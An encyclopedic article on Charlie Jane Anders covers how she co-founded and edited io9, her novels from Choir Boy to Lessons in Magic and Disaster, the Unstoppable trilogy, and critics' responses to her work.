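# Charlie Jane Anders: editor, science-fiction novelist and critic

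## From a small magazine to io9, 2002 to 2016

Charlie Jane Anders (born 1969) is an American novelist, editor and critic who works mostly in speculative fiction, which includes science fiction, fantasy and related genres. She helped start io9, a site about science and science fiction, in 2008 and left in 2016. Of her novels, *All the Birds in the Sky* (2016) has won the most prizes. She has won five Hugo Awards: one for a story, one for a book of writing advice, and three, shared with the journalist Annalee Newitz, for a podcast.

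Three science-fiction awards come up throughout Anders's career, and a different group votes on each. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, a yearly gathering that anyone can join for a fee, choose the Hugo winners. Members of the American association of professional science-fiction and fantasy writers choose the Nebula winners. Readers choose the Locus Award winners in a poll run by *Locus*, the field's trade magazine. Winning all three is a real achievement because it means pleasing both fans and colleagues, but it is different from persuading a panel of critics.

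### Before io9

Anders grew up in Mansfield, Connecticut, studied English and Asian literature at Cambridge, spent time in China and settled in San Francisco, according to the biographical note in Locus' January 2016 interview, *Charlie Jane Anders*. Her first science-fiction stories appeared in 1999, but much of her work over the next few years was bringing other writers together, in person or in a magazine.

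In 2001 Anders started Writers With Drinks at the Make-Out Room, the San Francisco bar that was its usual venue. The "spoken word variety show" put science-fiction writers on the same bill as literary novelists, poets and comedians. Anders hosted, and largely invented her introductions of the performers. The reviewer in Litseen's *WRITERS WITH DRINKS*, who found a packed house, imitated these introductions by claiming that Anders was a terminator sent back in time to stop George W. Bush, but that her wiring failed on the way and she founded a reading series instead. In 2009 she won the Emperor Norton Award, named after a San Franciscan who had declared himself emperor, for her work on the series and on io9. The show ran for two decades. Locus' *Photo Story* (2022) recorded the final one, "for a while at least", in September 2022.

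Anders and Newitz published the magazine *other*, spelled in lower case, from 2002 to 2007. Anders said in Locus' *Spotlight on* (2010) that its theme was not having a theme. They published the science-fiction writers Rudy Rucker and Terry Bisson, articles on human rights for clones, and interviews with people auditioning for *America's Next Top Model*. They raised money with events such as a Ballerina Pie Fight. The third issue, Other magazine (2004), sold for five dollars under the motto "a magazine for people who defy categories" and listed Anders as publisher and Newitz as editor. It contained a news item on why people recognize faces of their own race more easily, an essay against beach vacations, comics, poems, short stories and a piece by Anders called "The Boundary Police". The magazine came out three times a year and had non-profit status through the Institute for Unpopular Culture.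 Apart from the poems, most of this mix reappeared in io9, which ran research news alongside fiction, covered pop culture alongside politics, and favored the strange for its own sake.

Her first novel, *Choir Boy* (2005), has no fantastical elements. A twelve-year-old wants to stay a choirboy forever and takes drugs that suppress testosterone so that his voice won't break. SF Encyclopedia's *Anders, Charlie Jane* calls the book an "anatomy" of that attempt, and Anders later described it as an anti-coming-of-age story. It won a Lambda Literary Award, a prize for LGBTQ books, in the transgender category. In 2006 she and Newitz edited *She's Such a Geek*, an anthology of essays by women about science, technology and, in the words of the subtitle, "other nerdy stuff." By the time anyone offered them a website, they had already run a magazine and edited a book together on much the same subjects.

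### How io9 came about

Nick Denton, the founder of the blog company Gawker Media, asked Newitz in an instant-message conversation about doing a science-fiction blog. Newitz pictured a blog version of Comic-Con, the San Diego fan convention, but Denton kept saying that he wanted art and futurism as well as pop culture. Newitz replied that science would then need an equal place, as it had in *Omni*, a magazine that printed science journalism alongside science fiction. Newitz told this story in Gizmodo's *A Chat With the Founders of io9*, an interview with both founders for the site's tenth anniversary, and dated the conversation to 2007 in *We came from the future*, a page on Newitz's website, Techsploitation.

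Anders was the first hire, and she recalled having to compete for the job. For almost six months the staff practised by writing posts for a password-protected site that only they, Denton and a few others could open. They called this "blogging in the dark", and its purpose was to find the right tone. By Anders's account, they reasoned that people now lived in a world that science fiction had predicted, so science fiction was the story of that world and no longer a niche genre, and a site about it should speak to everybody. Newitz wanted a vision of the future that was neither silly nor hopeless.

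The working title was Futurista, which to Anders sounded a little like "barista" and a little like "Sandinista". They dropped it mainly because they couldn't get the web address. After other names had failed, Newitz turned to a friend, Gordon Lyon, who wrote the well-known network-scanning program Nmap and speculated in domain names in his spare time. He owned io9.com, which was short and sounded like the name of a moon. After buying it, they found out that people couldn't tell whether the middle character was the letter o or a zero. They also learned that Google was penalizing the address because a previous owner had used it for pornographic spam, so for several months hardly anyone could find io9 by searching.

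Press reports said io9 would launch "soon" in mid-November 2007 and "any day now" in early December, and Adweek's *More Info On Gawker's New Blog* then relayed word that it would not go live that week. It launched in the first days of January 2008 with an invented history for its name, which Boing Boing's *New SF blog* (2008) reprinted. In that story, io9s were sold as cheap time machines in the 2070s but were really brain implants that showed possible futures, and governments outlawed them because they drove so many users insane. Boing Boing found the site "lewd, funny, smart and irreverent". Comics Beat compared its look to *Wired* as designed by Martha Stewart's staff, and quoted the comics writer Warren Ellis, who thought it "just kind of dumb". Gawker was selling or closing several of its blogs at the time, and Newitz recalled in a 2015 farewell post on Gizmodo that neither founder had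 expected io9 to last more than a year.

### Founder or first hire

Sources disagree about Anders's title at io9. Newitz has written of founding the site "with Charlie Jane Anders", and SF Encyclopedia credits them both. A profile by the Knight Science Journalism Program, where Newitz had been a fellow, names Newitz alone as founding editor, and the 2016 interview in Locus calls Anders one of the "original contributors". At the launch, Beale's *Gawker Launches io9, A New Science Fiction Blog* listed Newitz as editor and Anders as senior associate editor. Boing Boing also credited a third person, the writer Kevin Kelly.

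These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Everyone who was there agrees that Denton approached Newitz, and Anders herself said in 2010 that Gawker went to Newitz, who "thought of including me". Anders was then the first person on the staff and spent about half a year working out what the site should be before it went public. "Co-founder" is a fair word for that, unless it is taken to mean that the original commission was also hers. Newitz uses the word in the same farewell post that opens with "I founded io9 back in 2008".

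Anders co-founded io9 in 2007, not in 2006 as some online biographies say. The conversation with Denton took place in 2007, and the six months of private blogging before the January 2008 launch would have begun around July. Neither founder describes anything happening in 2006.

### Loving it and criticizing it

In the anniversary interview, Anders said she was proudest that io9 made room both for enjoying popular culture and for "unstinting criticism" of its flaws, and didn't make readers choose. The founders cite two pieces about films, both from 2009, as examples.

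In June of that year Anders reviewed *Transformers: Revenge of the Fallen*, the second of Michael Bay's films about giant robots, as a masterpiece of the avant-garde. The review's title, which people quote in slightly different forms, was a variation on "Michael Bay finally made an art movie". The film has, as Newitz put it, very little narrative structure and a lot of spectacle. Anders kept a straight face and treated as intentional what an ordinary reviewer would call faults. *Art Film* (wjw, 2009), a post on the novelist Walter Jon Williams's blog, reproduces a passage in which the audience despairs as the world dissolves into whirling shapes, then discovers that it is free: "Nothing matters, effect precedes cause, fish spawn in mid-air". A moment later Bay is inviting everyone to let go in their adult diapers. Anders uses the vocabulary of an admiring critic to describe what sounds like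 a bombardment, and the reader gets a fairly good idea of what it is like to sit through the film.

It became the best-known thing she wrote for the site. At that summer's Comic-Con, the audience cheered when Newitz introduced her as its author. In November, D'Zurilla (2009) was still recommending it to readers of a *Los Angeles Times* blog in *Megan Fox's hotness makes this 'Transformers: ROTF' review even awesomer*, quoting a line about drowning in "hot chewing gum fondue".

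When the fourth *Transformers* film came out, a reviewer for the online magazine Strange Horizons criticized this approach, citing an io9 article that read the film as an avant-garde critique of patriarchy. The reviewer claimed to love that sort of playful reading but said it missed the experience of watching the film, which was boring. That is a reasonable complaint about a joke that has become a routine. It applies less to the 2009 review, which, judging by the passages people liked to quote, was entirely about how the film battered its audience.

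The other example began in December 2009, when Anders reviewed James Cameron's *Avatar* and, as she remembers it, was largely positive. A couple of days later Newitz published an essay headed "When will white people stop making movies like Avatar?" In the film, a white soldier goes to live among blue-skinned aliens, learns their ways and ends up leading them. Newitz compared it with *Dances with Wolves* and that year's *District 9*. Essence's *Does Sci-Fi Blockbuster 'Avatar' Have a Racist Subtext?* quoted Newitz's description of it as "a fantasy about race told from the point of view of White people". The Week's *Avatar's 'ugly' message* quoted the wider charge that well-meaning heroes of this type turn every story about people of color into a story about being white.

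Neither founder has said that they planned the two articles as a pair, and perhaps they didn't. But the sequence shows that the site had no official opinion to defend. Meredith Woerner, then the entertainment reporter, had been spending her days on the phone explaining to studio publicists what an "EYE-OH-NINE" was. She wrote in Gizmodo's *Fire Up the Ol' Time Machine, and Let's Remember io9's Greatest Hits* that she no longer had to after the essay, and that Anders and Newitz never worried aloud that a piece might lose them an invitation to a film set.

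io9 followed a different rule for books, which Anders explained in Locus in 2016. Readers have heard about a big film for months, she reasoned, so a critic helps them by telling them it's terrible. But they may never have heard of a new novel, and she worried that if they first heard it was bad, they would conclude "Don't read books." She generally didn't finish books she disliked and didn't review books she hadn't finished, so if she didn't review a book, she might have disliked it or just not had time for it. She made an exception for one much-praised debut about the slowing of the Earth's rotation, which she read to the end and found dumb, both as science and as a story. The rule was good for authors, but it also meant that io9's critics wrote little about what they thought was weak in books. Anders was a novelist as well as a critic, so she had an interest on both sides of the question.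 She acknowledged this but insisted it wasn't the only reason for the rule.

Most of the work was lighter. Staff tried to measure the largest explosion in science fiction, and a physicist and a biologist answered readers' questions in their columns. Lauren Davis, who started as an intern, remembered that Anders requested a list of humans who had punched aliens and that her highest term of praise was "bonkers". Anders said she often posted things just so she could talk about them in the comments, and the article she said she was proudest of was "What If Greedo Really Shot First?", a piece of *Star Wars* speculation. Newitz attributed the friendliness of the comments partly to a decision at the start to keep the staff as evenly balanced between men and women as possible. Some readers were experts. When Newitz wrote of a Maya "empire", Charles Mann, author of the history *1491*, explained in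 the comments why scholars say "civilization".

Locus' *Spotlight on* (2014) put io9's audience at more than five million readers a month. It grew to more than ten million, according to Newitz's website, which gives no date. The two figures may be from different years, but neither source includes an explanation of how readers were counted.

### Editor-in-chief, merger and departure

Anders was managing editor by 2010. According to Gizmodo's joking *Charlie Jane Anders bio*, she once started building a bridge to the 29th century and "fell off halfway across". A colleague who left in 2015 thanked her in a goodbye post on Gizmodo for being "the backbone of this site".

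Anders became editor-in-chief of io9 in January 2015, when Gawker moved Newitz to the top job at Gizmodo, its much larger technology site. Locus' *Newitz and Anders Move Up* (2015) and Reactor's *Annalee Newitz to Institute Future Initiative at Gizmodo* (2015) reported the change that month, and Newitz's own account agrees, though some reference works date it to 2014. Gawker was bringing its science and technology sites together under a plan called the Future Initiative. Anders would run io9, but the combined staff of more than 35 would report to Newitz (Nieman Lab, 2015).

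In November 2015 Gawker made io9 a section of Gizmodo. "We'll still exist as part of Gizmodo, and I'm still EiC," Anders wrote in a comment quoted by Comics Beat (2015). The old articles would stay online, and the io9 address would eventually lead to a Gizmodo page. Comics Beat thought that io9 had begun with a futurist agenda but had become one more source of *Game of Thrones* teasers and Marvel news, though with some excellent writing. Newitz left at the end of that month for the technology site Ars Technica, having learned over a year of managing both sites that they did not want to be a manager.

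Anders stayed five months longer. She had been writing fiction throughout, which surprised people who knew her only as a blogger. She told *Locus* that until 2011 or 2012 "nobody knew me for writing fiction". In a 2016 interview with the critic Adam Morgan for the *Chicago Review of Books*, she said she worked on io9 during the day, then took a long walk to a café and worked on fiction in the evening. She said she wasn't naturally disciplined, only a creature of habit, which was "the next best thing". But she did many of the most complicated revisions to *All the Birds in the Sky* during a five-week paid sabbatical that Gawker gave her on her fifth anniversary in the job.

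Her next book, the second of two she owed the publisher Tor under a 2014 contract, was more ambitious. The manuscript was "a huge mess" and wasn't improving while she did two jobs, so she left io9 in April 2016. Rob Bricken, who took over, recalled in Gizmodo's *Fare Thee Well, Space Travelers* that readers immediately declared the site a garbage fire. Anders called the decision to leave incredibly difficult, since io9 had been more or less her dream job and she had never stopped loving it. But she told Morgan that about two weeks after leaving, she had already made "incredible progress" on the novel.

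## The novels and stories for adults

The fiction Anders wrote in the evenings first reached a large audience in June 2011, when Tor published her story "Six Months, Three Days" on its website. The story won a Hugo and changed her mind about what sort of writer she was. She had relied mostly on jokes and strange ideas until then, but she began building her books around two people who matter to each other and can't agree.

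### "Six Months, Three Days"

Doug and Judy can both see the future. Doug sees a single future that is certain to happen, while Judy sees many possible futures and believes she can choose among them. They start dating although both know that the relationship will last exactly six months and three days and end very badly.

Doug and Judy take opposite sides in the old dispute between free will and determinism, the view that whatever happens was bound to happen. Judy believes she is choosing to start the affair, so she needs a reason to choose something she knows will hurt, whereas Doug doesn't see it as a decision. Waiting to see what happens can't prove Doug right, because each time something happens as he foresaw, Judy can answer that she saw it too, among other possibilities, and picked it. Only an event Doug hadn't foreseen would settle the argument, and it would prove Judy right. That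 possibility leaves room for suspense even though the title reveals when the couple will part.

The ending was the hard part. In a January 2016 interview with the podcast *The Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*, reprinted in the magazine *Lightspeed*, Anders said that the lovers "can't both be right, but they kind of both are right". The fantasy writer Jim C. Hines thought her solution "simultaneously tragic and scary and hopeful". Anders, whose father taught philosophy, was amazed when the interviewer mentioned that some philosophy classes were reading the story.

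The story won the 2012 Hugo for best novelette, a category for fiction between a short story and a novella in length. It was also a Nebula finalist and a runner-up for the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award. In 2013 NBC was preparing a television adaptation. In early 2016 Anders said she had no news of it, and that although she wrote about pop culture for a living, she still didn't fully understand how Hollywood worked.

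### *All the Birds in the Sky*

By the time of the Hugo, Anders had several unpublished novels. She had written two at once after *Choir Boy*, one literary and one apocalyptic. The literary one was never published, and she cut the apocalyptic one from 90,000 words to 20,000 for a series of anthologies. She then wrote a hardboiled fantasy about a leg-breaker for a magical crime syndicate. The people she showed it to said it was fun, but nobody got excited, and she felt that somebody else could have written it. The book she was writing alongside it, about a witch and a mad scientist, "felt like something only I could have written, for better or worse". It was also closer in tone to "Six Months, Three Days", which readers clearly liked, so she concentrated on that book.

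At the Nebula ceremony where "Six Months, Three Days" was a finalist, Anders told her editor at Tor, Patrick Nielsen Hayden, that *All the Birds in the Sky* existed only as a pile of handwritten notebooks and would be lost if her apartment burned down while she was away. Everyone at the table was horrified and told her to make a copy. Tor bought the novel in March 2014 as the first of two books and published it in January 2016.

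The original idea was "mad scientist versus witch", and Anders meant it as a comedy. She told Morgan that the two would be rivals who fought duels with ray gun and wand. Laurence, the scientist, was a parody of boy inventors such as the cartoon hero Jimmy Neutron, and Patricia, the witch, had an evil wizard to fight, as Harry Potter does. Anders also added aliens, and "put stuff in there until it broke". In about the sixth draft she noticed that she liked only the scenes with Laurence and Patricia together, so she rewrote the book to put them in the same room as often as the plot allowed.

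In the published version, Patricia is six when she discovers that she can talk to birds, though she can't do it at will. Laurence makes a time machine that jumps two seconds into the future, which is useless except for skipping the worst of an unpleasant moment, and later builds a supercomputer in his bedroom. They meet in junior high school, where both are outcasts. Their friendship is prickly because neither wants to catch the other's unpopularity. Then Patricia runs away after being accused of witchcraft and ends up at a school for witches, while Laurence's parents send him to a military reform school.

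About a hundred pages in, the story skips ten years. Patricia and Laurence meet again at a party, in a world of superstorms, earthquakes and wars. Glenn (2022) explains in *HADRON AGE SF (10)* that Laurence now works with a group of inventors on a wormhole generator, which might let a tenth of humankind escape to another planet. The witches won't accept that and intend to repair the damage people have done to nature, at humanity's expense if necessary. Patricia and Laurence are on opposite sides, and each side thinks the emergency justifies its plan. Anders didn't want readers to have to share the characters' belief that the end was near, so she had one of them describe the crisis as "just an adjustment in our standard of living".

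Laurence's computer grows into an artificial intelligence that runs across a huge network of tablets. SF Encyclopedia treats the AI as incidental to the novel, but Anders gave it more weight. By her account, it creates a new way for people to interact, and the plot resolves partly because they find better connections with each other. In 2025 she told Strange Horizons that empathy runs through the book as something that "different entities in different ways are trying to foster". The AI thus works on the same problem as Patricia and Laurence, how to get along with other people, rather than acting as a third party in the war between science and magic. At the end, Patricia and Laurence reconcile and combine their methods.

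To join the two genres, Anders made the science as plausible as she could, reasoning that cartoonish science would be indistinguishable from magic and leave nothing to contrast. The physicist and the biologist who had written columns for io9 helped her. For the wormhole, she proposed that gravity is weak in our universe because most of it is in another dimension. She tried this on the physicist, Dave Goldberg, and "he didn't throw up". Magic could stay dreamlike, but it needed a structure too, so she invented two schools, healers and tricksters, which had once been opposed but had merged because the best witches needed both. That history prepares readers for the larger reconciliation. Inventing the schools also let her avoid borrowing from real magical traditions and getting them wrong.

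Nielsen Hayden liked to say that *All the Birds in the Sky* was the first book to be both science fiction and fantasy. Anders wasn't sure about "first", and told Locus that it depended on whether any magic makes a book fantasy. She worried more about the novel's other mixtures. It begins as a book for teenagers and turns into one for adults. The narrator mostly stays inside one character's head but occasionally knows things that no character could. In one scene Patricia and Laurence watch strangers' shoes go by on an escalator and guess at their owners' lives, and the narrator mentions that one guess is correct. Anders expected readers to throw the book across the room at that point.

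Anders did cut one large risk from *All the Birds in the Sky*. The original ending ran to 50 or 60 pages and had a further revelation that "would have turned everything on its head", according to *The Alt Ending of All the Birds in the Sky (Part 1)* (Anders, 2021).

Most reviewers enjoyed the mixture. The Los Angeles Times review, *Charlie Jane Anders’ ‘All the Birds in the Sky’ has the hallmarks* (2016), praised a funny and moving story that "explodes the boundaries between science fiction and fantasy". Richard Webb, writing for the British Fantasy Society, admired the pace and the imagery but not the romance. He thought the adult reunion was a "plot contrivance" with "a sense of inevitability to it". That objection is central because Anders had rebuilt the book around the romance. Gary K. Wolfe, the critic for *Locus*, called the childhood part "an absolutely terrific YA novel" and the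 rest "a bit wobbly from time to time", though by then he liked the characters too much to mind.

*All the Birds in the Sky* won the Nebula Award for best novel, the Locus Award for best fantasy novel and the Crawford Award, a prize for a writer's first fantasy book. It was also a finalist for the 2017 Hugo. It was Anders's first speculative novel, and people often call it her debut, though she had published her first novel, *Choir Boy*, eleven years earlier.

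### *The City in the Middle of the Night*

In early 2014, two years before *All the Birds in the Sky* came out, Anders decided to make her next novel as different from it as possible. She told Morgan that a different book would show she could do something else if the first one failed, and would keep her from getting stuck writing the same thing again if it succeeded. She had seen plenty of authors become known for one trick, such as puns in their titles, until readers either wanted nothing else or stopped wanting it.

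So she left out the jokes. She may also have been responding to Lois Tilton, who reviewed short fiction for *Locus* online and had accused her of using quirky humor to hide flaws in her stories. Anders thought this wasn't entirely fair, but admitted that she sometimes joked to avoid working out what her characters were going through.

*The City in the Middle of the Night* (2019) takes place in the far future on January, a tidally locked planet. January turns on its axis once per orbit, so the same side always faces its sun, just as the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. The day side is boiling hot, the night side is frozen, and the human settlers, whose ancestors arrived after generations aboard a starship, live in the strip of permanent twilight between them. Anders wrote in *The Atlantic* that reading the research on such planets led her to think about how people could adapt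 to one, though she had to trade some accuracy for drama.

There are two main cities, and each has taken a different political idea to an extreme. In Xiosphant the authorities control what everyone does and punish any deviation severely. Rival criminal gangs run Argelo, which has no government. Sophie, a student in Xiosphant, is in love with her roommate Bianca, a campus radical. When Bianca steals something, Sophie takes the blame, and the authorities throw her out of the city to freeze. One of the "crocodiles" saves her. These creatures, which humans consider dangerous predators, are an intelligent, telepathic species that lived on January long before people came. Sophie learns to communicate with them and secretly goes home, on the understanding that she will keep visiting.

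The other main character, Mouth, is a trader who belonged to a nomadic people called the Citizens until a violent disaster on the road destroyed them. Bianca's search for help with her political plans brings the two stories together and sends the characters across the planet. People get hurt in both Xiosphant and Argelo, and neither city is a cure for the other. Sophie's best hope is with the creatures outside the walls.

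Jason Sheehan of NPR, the American public radio network, described the novel as being about "how grand social ideas break, and who gets hurt worst in the breaking". In the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Rebecca Evans compared the paired cities with those in Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, which sets an anarchist society against a capitalist one. She read the book as climate fiction about how to live decently in a ruined environment, rather than as a warning. Adam Roberts, a science-fiction novelist, was less enthusiastic in *The Guardian*. He found some of the characters judgmental and self-righteous, though he warmed to them. He thought the slow reconciliation between humans and aliens was "well done" but not very original, and it reminded him of *Star Trek* episodes with Captain Picard. He has a point about the outline, since misunderstood monsters are common in the genre. Evans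 bases her case for the book more on how honestly the characters deal with one another.

*City* won the 2020 Locus Award for best science-fiction novel, so Anders had now won that poll for both fantasy and science fiction. The book was also a Hugo finalist and made the shortlist for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, Britain's main prize for a science-fiction novel, which went to Namwali Serpell's *The Old Drift*. Anders returned to the planet January in a short sequel, "If You Take My Meaning" (2020).

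### Shorter work

Anders wrote her harshest story, "Don't Press Charges and I Won't Sue," between those two novels. It came out of her fears in the weeks before Donald Trump's first inauguration and appeared in *Boston Review*'s 2017 anthology *Global Dystopias*. An organization named Love and Dignity for Everyone kidnaps Rachel, a trans woman, to move her mind into a man's corpse. During the procedure, the corpse speaks whenever she tries to and turns her screams into docile requests. The man supervising it is a childhood friend. Anders has read the story aloud only once because she found it too upsetting. It won the 2018 Sturgeon Award, and she included it in *Even Greater Mistakes* (2021), a collection of her most important stories, which won a Locus Award. The collection shows a harsher side of Anders to readers who know only the novels and think of her as a gentle writer. So does *Rock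 Manning Goes for Broke* (2018), a novella she made from one of the abandoned novels, about slapstick and local tyranny in an America that is falling apart.

### *Lessons in Magic and Disaster*

Anders's next novel for adults, *Lessons in Magic and Disaster*, came out in August 2025. She described how it began in *Lessons in Magic and Disaster is OUT TODAY. Here's the origin story* (2025), a post in her newsletter, *Happy Dancing*. In 2019 she noticed that she had read many books in which an old wizard teaches a young person magic, but none in which the young person does the teaching. She wrote a cute opening about a daughter and her mother, felt that it had no emotional core, and put it away.

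Then her father died of COVID-19 in April 2020, when the family could neither hold a funeral nor mourn together. Her mother was alone in an apartment on the other side of the country. Anders called her every day, often for an hour or two, and they talked about her father, the marriage and history, which her mother had taught for decades. During the day Anders wrote space battles for her young-adult trilogy. At night she secretly wrote the other book in bed, with a notebook and a shot of whiskey. She insists that the characters aren't herself and her mother, and the novel contains one passing mention of COVID. She took from that year the experience of getting to know a parent as a person.

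Jamie, the daughter in the novel, is a young trans woman who is writing a doctoral thesis on eighteenth-century literature and practises magic in private. She finds a place that people built and then abandoned, where nature is creeping back in, and casts a spell there for what she wants. The hard part is knowing exactly what she wants. Her mother, Serena, has spent years hiding in an old one-room schoolhouse since the death of her wife, Mae, and no longer seems to want anything. Jamie decides to teach her magic so that she will start wanting things again. She only gradually discovers that this plan is mistaken, because a grieving person may have to heal before she can want anything.

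Two other strands run alongside this one. In flashbacks, Serena is a lesbian activist in the 1990s who meets Mae, goes to law school and raises a trans child. In the third strand, Jamie investigates *Emily*, an anonymous novel that Anders invented and dates on her website to 1749, though she had earlier given the year as 1747. Jamie's research leads her to a scandal of the 1730s involving Charlotte Charke, a real actor who wore men's clothes on stage and lived as a man offstage. Anders made up the scandal, but the background is real. She had been taught in college that Jane Austen was the first great woman novelist, but while researching the book she found many popular women writers from two generations earlier. The three strands come together when Jamie finds something in the old story that can help her mother.

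Wolfe also reviewed this novel for *Locus*, calling it her "most mature and personal novel to date, as well as her finest". *Kirkus* gave it a starred review and said that it "strongly recalls" *Possession*, A. S. Byatt's novel about scholars on the trail of a secret Victorian love affair. *Publishers Weekly* recommended it as "a cozy escape that still challenges". Anders chose these lines for her website, so they don't show what the reviewers disliked. In November 2025, Anders reported in *Happy Dancing* that *Kirkus* had put the book on its list of the year's best science fiction and fantasy.

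In *Everything You Need to Know About My Next Novel!* (2025), written six months before the novel's publication, Anders said she felt she had to prove herself as an adult author "all over again". She explained that bookshops had become quicker to remove new books that didn't sell at once, and that advance orders were the best defense. She offered anyone who ordered early deleted scenes from *All the Birds in the Sky*, its discarded ending, and the opening of a sequel.

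### The sequel and the next novel

The sequel has the working title *All the Seeds in the Ground*. In February 2025 Anders promised early buyers its first 10,000 words, which formed a complete story but also set up the rest. By June, in *I Still Miss My Luddite Web Browser* (2025), the offer had grown to roughly 30,000 words, and some readers have had that part of the unfinished book since that summer. In a December 2025 announcement in *Happy Dancing*, Anders mentioned "making tons of progress on my next novel" but didn't say which novel she meant. In July 2026 her website was still promoting *Lessons in Magic and Disaster* and listed nothing after it.

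A shorter book may come first. Anders told Strange Horizons in 2025 that she had rewritten "Not To Mention Jack", a story the magazine published in 2002, as a novella and sent it to her publisher, which had not yet accepted it. Jack, like Satan, appears whenever anyone says his name. In the original, a woman with a crush on him won't stop talking about him, and he traps her in a building that crushes her spirits. Anders now considers that plot lazy and rather misogynistic. She also realized, about twenty-four years later, that a man who needs people never to mention him would be foolish to work as a con artist.

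## The Unstoppable trilogy, the writing guide and the comics

Anders began a young adult (YA) book in spring 2016, around the time she left io9, and worked on it in her spare time while she struggled with *The City in the Middle of the Night*. By August 2017 she had written about 40,000 words, and Tor Teen, Tor's imprint for young readers, bought a trilogy. "I'm a YA author at last!" she tweeted. *Tor Teen Acquires "Coming of Age in Outer Space" Trilogy* (2017), the publisher's announcement that October, announced the first volume for late 2019 or early 2020, but it came out in April 2021.

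### Why teenagers

Anders had noticed that YA was no longer all dystopias like *The Hunger Games*. Her usual example, which she gave in Den of Geek's *Charlie Jane Anders on Writing the YA Space Opera*, was Marie Lu's *Warcross*, about teenagers in a virtual-reality gaming tournament that someone is trying to sabotage. It was the kind of fast adventure she had loved as a child. She had also always wanted to write a space opera, a large-scale adventure among the stars like *Star Wars*.

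The premise came from her teens. Anders had a learning disability, but her schools also considered her gifted, so in junior high she moved between remedial and advanced classes. She kept hearing that she wasn't living up to her potential, as she recalled in BookPage's *Spaceship, take me away* (2021). She used to imagine that she was secretly an alien and that a spaceship would come to collect her.

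She also expected teenagers to be less nervous than adults about politics or queerness in a novel, though she knew that people usually say the opposite. In Publishers Weekly's *Q & A with Charlie Jane Anders*, she said that adult readers need guidance with these subjects, whereas teenagers have grown up with both on the internet.

Anders went through a pile of YA novels to see which used the first person or the present tense and how long the chapters were. She found no single formula, but most had short chapters, strong emotion and something happening on every page. The narrator's voice took a lot of trial and error. Anders wanted it to be snarky and funny without the self-mockery of adults, she explained in Books Beyond Binaries' *Victories Greater than Death*. In an early version the heroine spent too long on Earth, and Anders's editor wanted her in space much sooner. The teenagers also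 had to make the choices that moved the plot, whereas characters in an adult novel can sometimes drift along with events.

### *Victories Greater Than Death*

Tina Mains finds out on her twelfth birthday that she isn't human. She is a clone of Captain Thaoh Argentian, a dead alien war hero whose crew hid Tina on Earth as a baby with a beacon in her chest. When Tina is seventeen, the beacon lights up, and she escapes to Argentian's old ship with her best friend Rachael Townsend, a shy artist.

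The ship belongs to the Royal Fleet, which is fighting a genocidal force named the Compassion. Publishers Weekly's *Victories Greater than Death* quotes a line explaining the name, "as in 'putting you out of your misery'". The Compassion's leader, Marrant, can do worse than kill people, because everyone who knew his victims, including their families, remembers them with disgust. In an endorsement on *Victories, Dreams and Promises*, Anders' web page for the trilogy, Russell T. Davies, who has run *Doctor Who*, wrote that inventing a new evil superpower "should be impossible".

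The crew tries to give Tina all of Argentian's memories, but only partly succeeds. She gets the captain's knowledge and skills without her feelings or memories of her past, so she can recognize alien technology on sight but still has to learn for herself how to be a hero. A complete transfer would have replaced Tina with somebody else, which more or less happens two books later.

Anders first planned to send Tina into space with classmates, but found that boring. Instead, brilliant teenagers from several countries each choose to board what she called a "flying pizza tray". They include Elza Monteiro, a trans girl and hacker from São Paulo, and Wang Yiwei, who leaves partly because his girlfriend has just broken up with him. The international cast also helped Anders make the aliens as alien as she could. She thought that *Star Trek* often used alien species to represent human ethnic groups,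 and she preferred to have actual Asian characters.

In a "chosen one" story, one person is destined to save everybody, and that person's friends become assistants. Tina treats her friends that way at first, telling them to stay on the ship while she handles the danger. She can win only by relying on them, an alternative Anders calls the "chosen family". Elza, who has more reason to distrust authority, challenges Tina's dreams of heroism.

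In one draft, Rachael begged to go home, but Anders then realized that an artist would want to be the first human to draw space. In the finished book, Rachael runs from bullies but stands her ground against a monster. Anders told Sdao in *5 Questions for Charlie Jane Anders* that the hardest scene to get right was one before the final battle, in which Rachael tells Tina why she admires her. The novel begins and ends with Rachael and Tina together.

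The biggest change to the trilogy came from a scene that wasn't in the outline. Anders was writing short adventures to give Tina some experience, and in one of them Tina kills people for the first time. She falls apart, and by the end of the book she has vowed never to kill again. Anders wrote in *I Can't Stop Writing About Violence*, a 2025 newsletter essay, that the vow "torpedoed my carefully laid plans" for the sequels. Mouth, the trader in *The City in the Middle of the Night*, loses the ability to fight in much the same way, but Anders didn't notice the similarity until she wrote the essay.

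The book introduces gender through the EverySpeak, the crew's universal translator. Anders reasoned that it would have to be partly telepathic, since no database could hold the languages of a million worlds, and that it could therefore also stop people from getting each other's pronouns wrong. So Tina hears everyone she meets give a name and a pronoun, except for those who don't use pronouns. Anders described this as wish fulfillment. She also made a rule that nobody touches anybody without asking, except in fight scenes.

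The trans reviewer in Kara.Reviews' *Review of Victories Greater Than Death* found the novel's use of pronouns "very powerful" and thought it valuable for young readers to see characters ask "Can I hug you?" But the reviewer also thought the book rushed Tina into the war before its scale could sink in, and found most of the human crew "somewhat one note". LaShawn M. Wanak, in Lightspeed's *Book Review*, called the novel "a book of absolute joy" but wanted more of the aliens. These complaints stem from the book's fast pace, which Anders's editor had asked for, and its 288 pages, which leave little room to develop the cast.

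### *Dreams Bigger Than Heartbreak*

The second book (2022) sends Tina to the Royal Space Academy and focuses more on Rachael and Elza. Rachael hasn't been able to make art since she took control of an alien weapon with her mind in the first book, according to School Library Journal's *Dreams Bigger Than Heartbreak*. She doesn't want people to treat her as a savior. Elza wants to become a princess, which here means wearing a crown that connects her to the godlike artificial minds in the Palace of Scented Tears.

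This tests the chosen-hero idea more than anything in the first book. Tina could learn to value her friends and still be the heroine of every scene, but now her friends have troubles she can't solve. The Royal Fleet also looks less heroic. Anders thought of it as partly representing the United States, and wanted to ask whether that was "necessarily all good".

She treats the trilogy's ancient gods with even less respect. In the first book, the crew finds an ancient butterfly-shaped structure woven around two stars. Science fiction often leaves the builders of such structures beyond human understanding. Anders said she enjoys those stories but considers the approach partly a cop-out, according to *Episode 128 Transcript* from Our Opinions Are Correct, the podcast she hosts with Newitz. Her own gods are petty, and their squabble is making the whole galaxy suffer. Rachael, who is normally quiet,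 tells them that everyone will forget them.

Reviewers liked the change of focus. The Geekiary's *“Dreams Bigger Than Heartbreak” by Charlie Jane Anders* judged the book better than its predecessor. *The Galaxy-Rocking Romp of Charlie Jane Anders’ Dreams Bigger Than Heartbreak* (2022) was also enthusiastic, but it appeared on the publisher's own site.

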